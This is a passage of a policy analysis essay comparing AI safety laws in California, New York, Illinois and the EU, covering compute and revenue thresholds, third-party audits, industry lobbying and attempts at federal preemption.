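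OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. OpenAI still preferred federal rules, but one of its representatives told an Illinois committee that the three states could set a "de facto national direction of travel" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). This was quite a change from its letter to Wiener two years earlier. When it backed the Illinois bill, OpenAI already faced laws in two large states and there was no federal law to replace them, so a third state law with nearly the same text was better for the company than one with different requirements.

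TechNet objected to the audit because there were no national standards for auditors to apply. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, answered that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. After requests from several parties, including Anthropic and the safety group Secure AI, legislators later amended the bill to clarify who could conduct an audit and what it should include. They also ruled out private lawsuits and postponed the main duties to January 2028.

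The audit is the advocates' clearest gain since SB 53, because legislators in California and New York had both dropped it. But it is limited, because the auditor checks only whether a developer has followed its own plan, so a developer with a weak plan can pass. Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, made this criticism himself and wanted outside experts to judge whether a model was ready for release. And although TechNet lost, two of the most important companies under the law had accepted it.

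### Computation, cost and revenue

California, New York and Illinois all kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A draft of California's SB 53 and the original version of New York's RAISE Act also set a threshold of $100 million in training compute costs, but the final versions of both use annual revenue of $500 million instead. Illinois uses the same computation and revenue thresholds as California. In California, a developer that meets only the computation threshold must publish a short report on each new model but does not need a full safety plan.

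Suppose a start-up has raised $2 billion from investors, spends $300 million on computation to train a model and earns $20 million a year. The original RAISE Act would have imposed all its duties on the company, but the final version imposes few of them until it earns $500 million a year, even if its model is the most capable in the world.

Technical critics have two main complaints about thresholds based on computation or its cost. One, which Newsom shared, is that they miss small but dangerous models. Distillation from a larger model makes these cheaper to build, and so do better algorithms. If the computation a given ability needs halves every *h* months, an ability that once took 10²⁶ operations will take 10²⁵ after

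h × log₂(10) ≈ 3.3h months

This is a little over two years if the amount halves every eight months, and more than three years if it halves every year.

The other complaint is that thresholds catch harmless models. Chamber of Progress made both complaints about the $100 million test in its letter on SB 53 and added that the price of computation keeps changing. Even a threshold measured in operations instead of dollars covers more models as developers grow. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ operations when Illinois passed its law, but analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

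Critics of compute thresholds usually want the law to be based on what a model can do and how people use it. Defenders reply that regulators need to know whom to supervise before anyone has tested the model. A developer can estimate its training computation in advance, but the model's abilities become clear only after training. If the law applied only to models with dangerous abilities, somebody would have to test every model to find out which ones it covered. On this view, the threshold selects developers for closer attention, and the developer of a harmless model that exceeds it has some paperwork to do.

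That is a good answer to the complaint about harmless models, at least while the duties are light, but a weaker one to the complaint about dangerous models below the threshold, because these state laws exempt those models entirely. Regulators can reduce the problem by updating the threshold or adding other tests.

On the whole, the final laws deal with the technical criticism worse than the drafts did, which suggests that the criticism did not cause the switch to revenue. Revenue does not help identify small dangerous models. The original RAISE Act responded directly to the first complaint by covering models distilled from a frontier model, but the amendments removed this provision. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to a California Legislature analysis. In the final law, a state department only reviews the definitions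 each year and recommends changes. The final laws do improve on the drafts in one respect, by counting computation used in fine-tuning and other later training towards the 10²⁶ threshold.

A revenue test addresses the complaint about too many models, since few of the 200 models expected by 2030 are likely to come from companies that earn $500 million a year. It also resembles Dean Ball's proposal to regulate leading companies as companies. But it is not the test based on abilities and uses that the critics in Chamber of Progress had asked for.

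Politics explains the switch better. Opponents of SB 1047 had said it would hurt start-ups and academics, and a revenue test is an easy way to show that a bill won't. Amodei has said that Anthropic proposed an early version of the exemption. Large developers gain little from it directly, because they earn too much to qualify. Start-ups and the venture capital firms that own shares in them are the most likely to benefit. Venture capitalists were among the most active opponents of the New York bill.

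Lobbying is a weaker explanation for New York's removal of the distillation clause. According to Lapowsky, the sponsors had included the clause so that the law would cover the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and American companies would presumably have been happy to keep it. It was also the one provision that a China hawk might have defended. The simplest explanation is that Hochul decided to copy California's text.

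### The European threshold

The EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American number, as DLA Piper (2025) notes. For the usual kind of language model, a good estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. This gives roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the European threshold and below the American one.

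A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the European Commission. Unless it rebuts the presumption, it must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because many businesses use it. Unlike the American states, which make computation a fixed condition, the EU treats it as a presumption that either side can challenge, which answers much of the technical criticism.

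These duties nearly disappeared in the last weeks of negotiation. The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI, such as hiring, and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. In June 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament voted for duties covering all the models behind such systems. France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against this in November 2023. They wanted the law to regulate only uses of AI, and companies to follow codes of conduct, without penalties at first.

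France had an interest in protecting Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring, which argued that rules on models would keep European developers from catching up with American ones. Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, was one of its advisers. Germany had a smaller developer, Aleph Alpha. But the Future of Life Institute had been asking since 2021 for the law to cover general-purpose systems, and AI researchers joined it in urging governments to keep binding duties. They argued that a company building an application can't fix a dangerous flaw in a model it only rents.

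Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. It gave developers of all general-purpose models fairly light duties on documentation and copyright, with exceptions for open models, and imposed safety duties only on developers of models above the compute threshold. GPT-4 was thought to be one of the few models above it. Mistral therefore escaped the heaviest duties for the time being, while Parliament kept the principle that some models need binding rules. President Macron still complained days later that Europe was regulating things it would no longer invent.

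Lindblom's theory of structural power explains who resisted, since the two largest economies with AI developers of their own led the opposition, but it doesn't explain why they lost on whether to have rules for these models at all. Parliament could refuse to pass the law without such rules, whereas in New York the governor had the last word. Safety groups and scientists had helped put the subject on Parliament's agenda, but many members also wanted the rules to protect copyright and consumers, so it is hard to say how much of the result the safety groups caused.

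Under the AI Act, these duties apply from August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them with fines from August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how developers can comply. Mistral and most leading American developers signed it, but Meta refused.

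### Who may overrule the states

American developers could also escape state laws by getting the federal government to override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt, through the defence bill that December, also failed.

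The coalition against these attempts was much broader than the AI safety movement. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors had written to Congress against the ten-year ban. Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media campaigned against it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a weaker version but withdrew her support because she thought it would let technology companies exploit children. Most of these opponents were more concerned with protecting state laws on subjects such as chatbots for children and faked images than with catastrophic risk, and a ban on all AI laws threatened those laws too.

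On 11 December 2025 President Trump tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. His executive order told the attorney general to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, said his state would go on regulating AI. The American Civil Liberties Union and other civil society groups also objected, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). David Sacks promised that the administration would leave state laws on children's online safety alone.

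That promise could divide the coalition, because child-safety groups have less reason to defend SB 53 if their own laws are protected. A draft federal bill of June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, went further. It would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, including those of California, New York and Illinois, but left states free to regulate how people use AI. Lau and colleagues report that safety advocates, labour groups and other organisations criticised it.

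Yet the draft was stricter than the laws it would replace. It required audits twice a year and set penalties of up to $1 million a day. An advocate who cared only about the duties on developers in the next three years might reasonably have accepted it. The argument for refusing is that states can act when Congress doesn't, and a later Congress could weaken the federal duties while keeping the ban on state laws.

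After the 2026 elections, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-author of the June draft, was revising another bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only less strict state laws. Lau and colleagues add that her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Even Chamber of Progress, which had opposed SB 53, called on the new Congress to set safety standards (Dille 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). As of early December, Congress had not overridden any of the three state laws.

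### What advocates obtained without the hawks

Safety advocates can win without China hawks as allies. Three US states and the EU have adopted binding rules for developers, and hawks led none of these campaigns. In New York, Leading the Future opposed the bill by arguing that it would "open the door for China to win". Mistral made a similar argument against the EU's rules, but about American rivals.

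The evidence better fits a weaker claim, that advocates in the United States need at least one leading developer to accept the text. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 and, with OpenAI, SB 315. New York's final law was mostly the same as SB 53. SB 1047, which most of the industry opposed and Anthropic endorsed only weakly, failed. The EU is the best counterexample, although its threshold at first did not cover the European company that had complained the most.

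American advocates made major concessions, giving up the power to stop a dangerous release, the liability in SB 1047, and most early warnings of incidents. The Secure AI Project, another sponsor of SB 53, wrote in support of the bill that its demands on large companies were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". It had a reason to play them down, since it wanted the bill passed. Making a voluntary promise binding still has some value, because a company under commercial pressure can't quietly drop it. But the state laws forbid very little apart from false statements, broken safety plans and retaliation against certain whistleblowers, whereas the export controls that the hawks supported forbid some sales.

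The most useful evidence about causes would come from California, because New York and Illinois both copied its text. Researchers should compare the drafts of SB 53 from July, 2 September and 5 September 2025 with the letters that companies and safety groups sent in those months. Wiener wrote to several AI companies that summer to ask for suggestions. If a reply proposed the $500 million test or the narrow definition of a whistleblower before it appeared in a draft, that company probably had influence. If the wording first appeared in a message from Encode or the governor's staff, the advocates or Newsom may have made the concession before anyone forced them to.

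The San Francisco Public Press asked for these records and received only letters to committees. The legislature withheld Wiener's correspondence under an exemption that allows secrecy but doesn't require it, so he or the companies could still release it. In New York, it would be almost as informative to know when Hochul's staff first decided to use California's text. If they decided before the advertising campaign began, the advertisements can't explain the choice, though earlier private lobbying still could.
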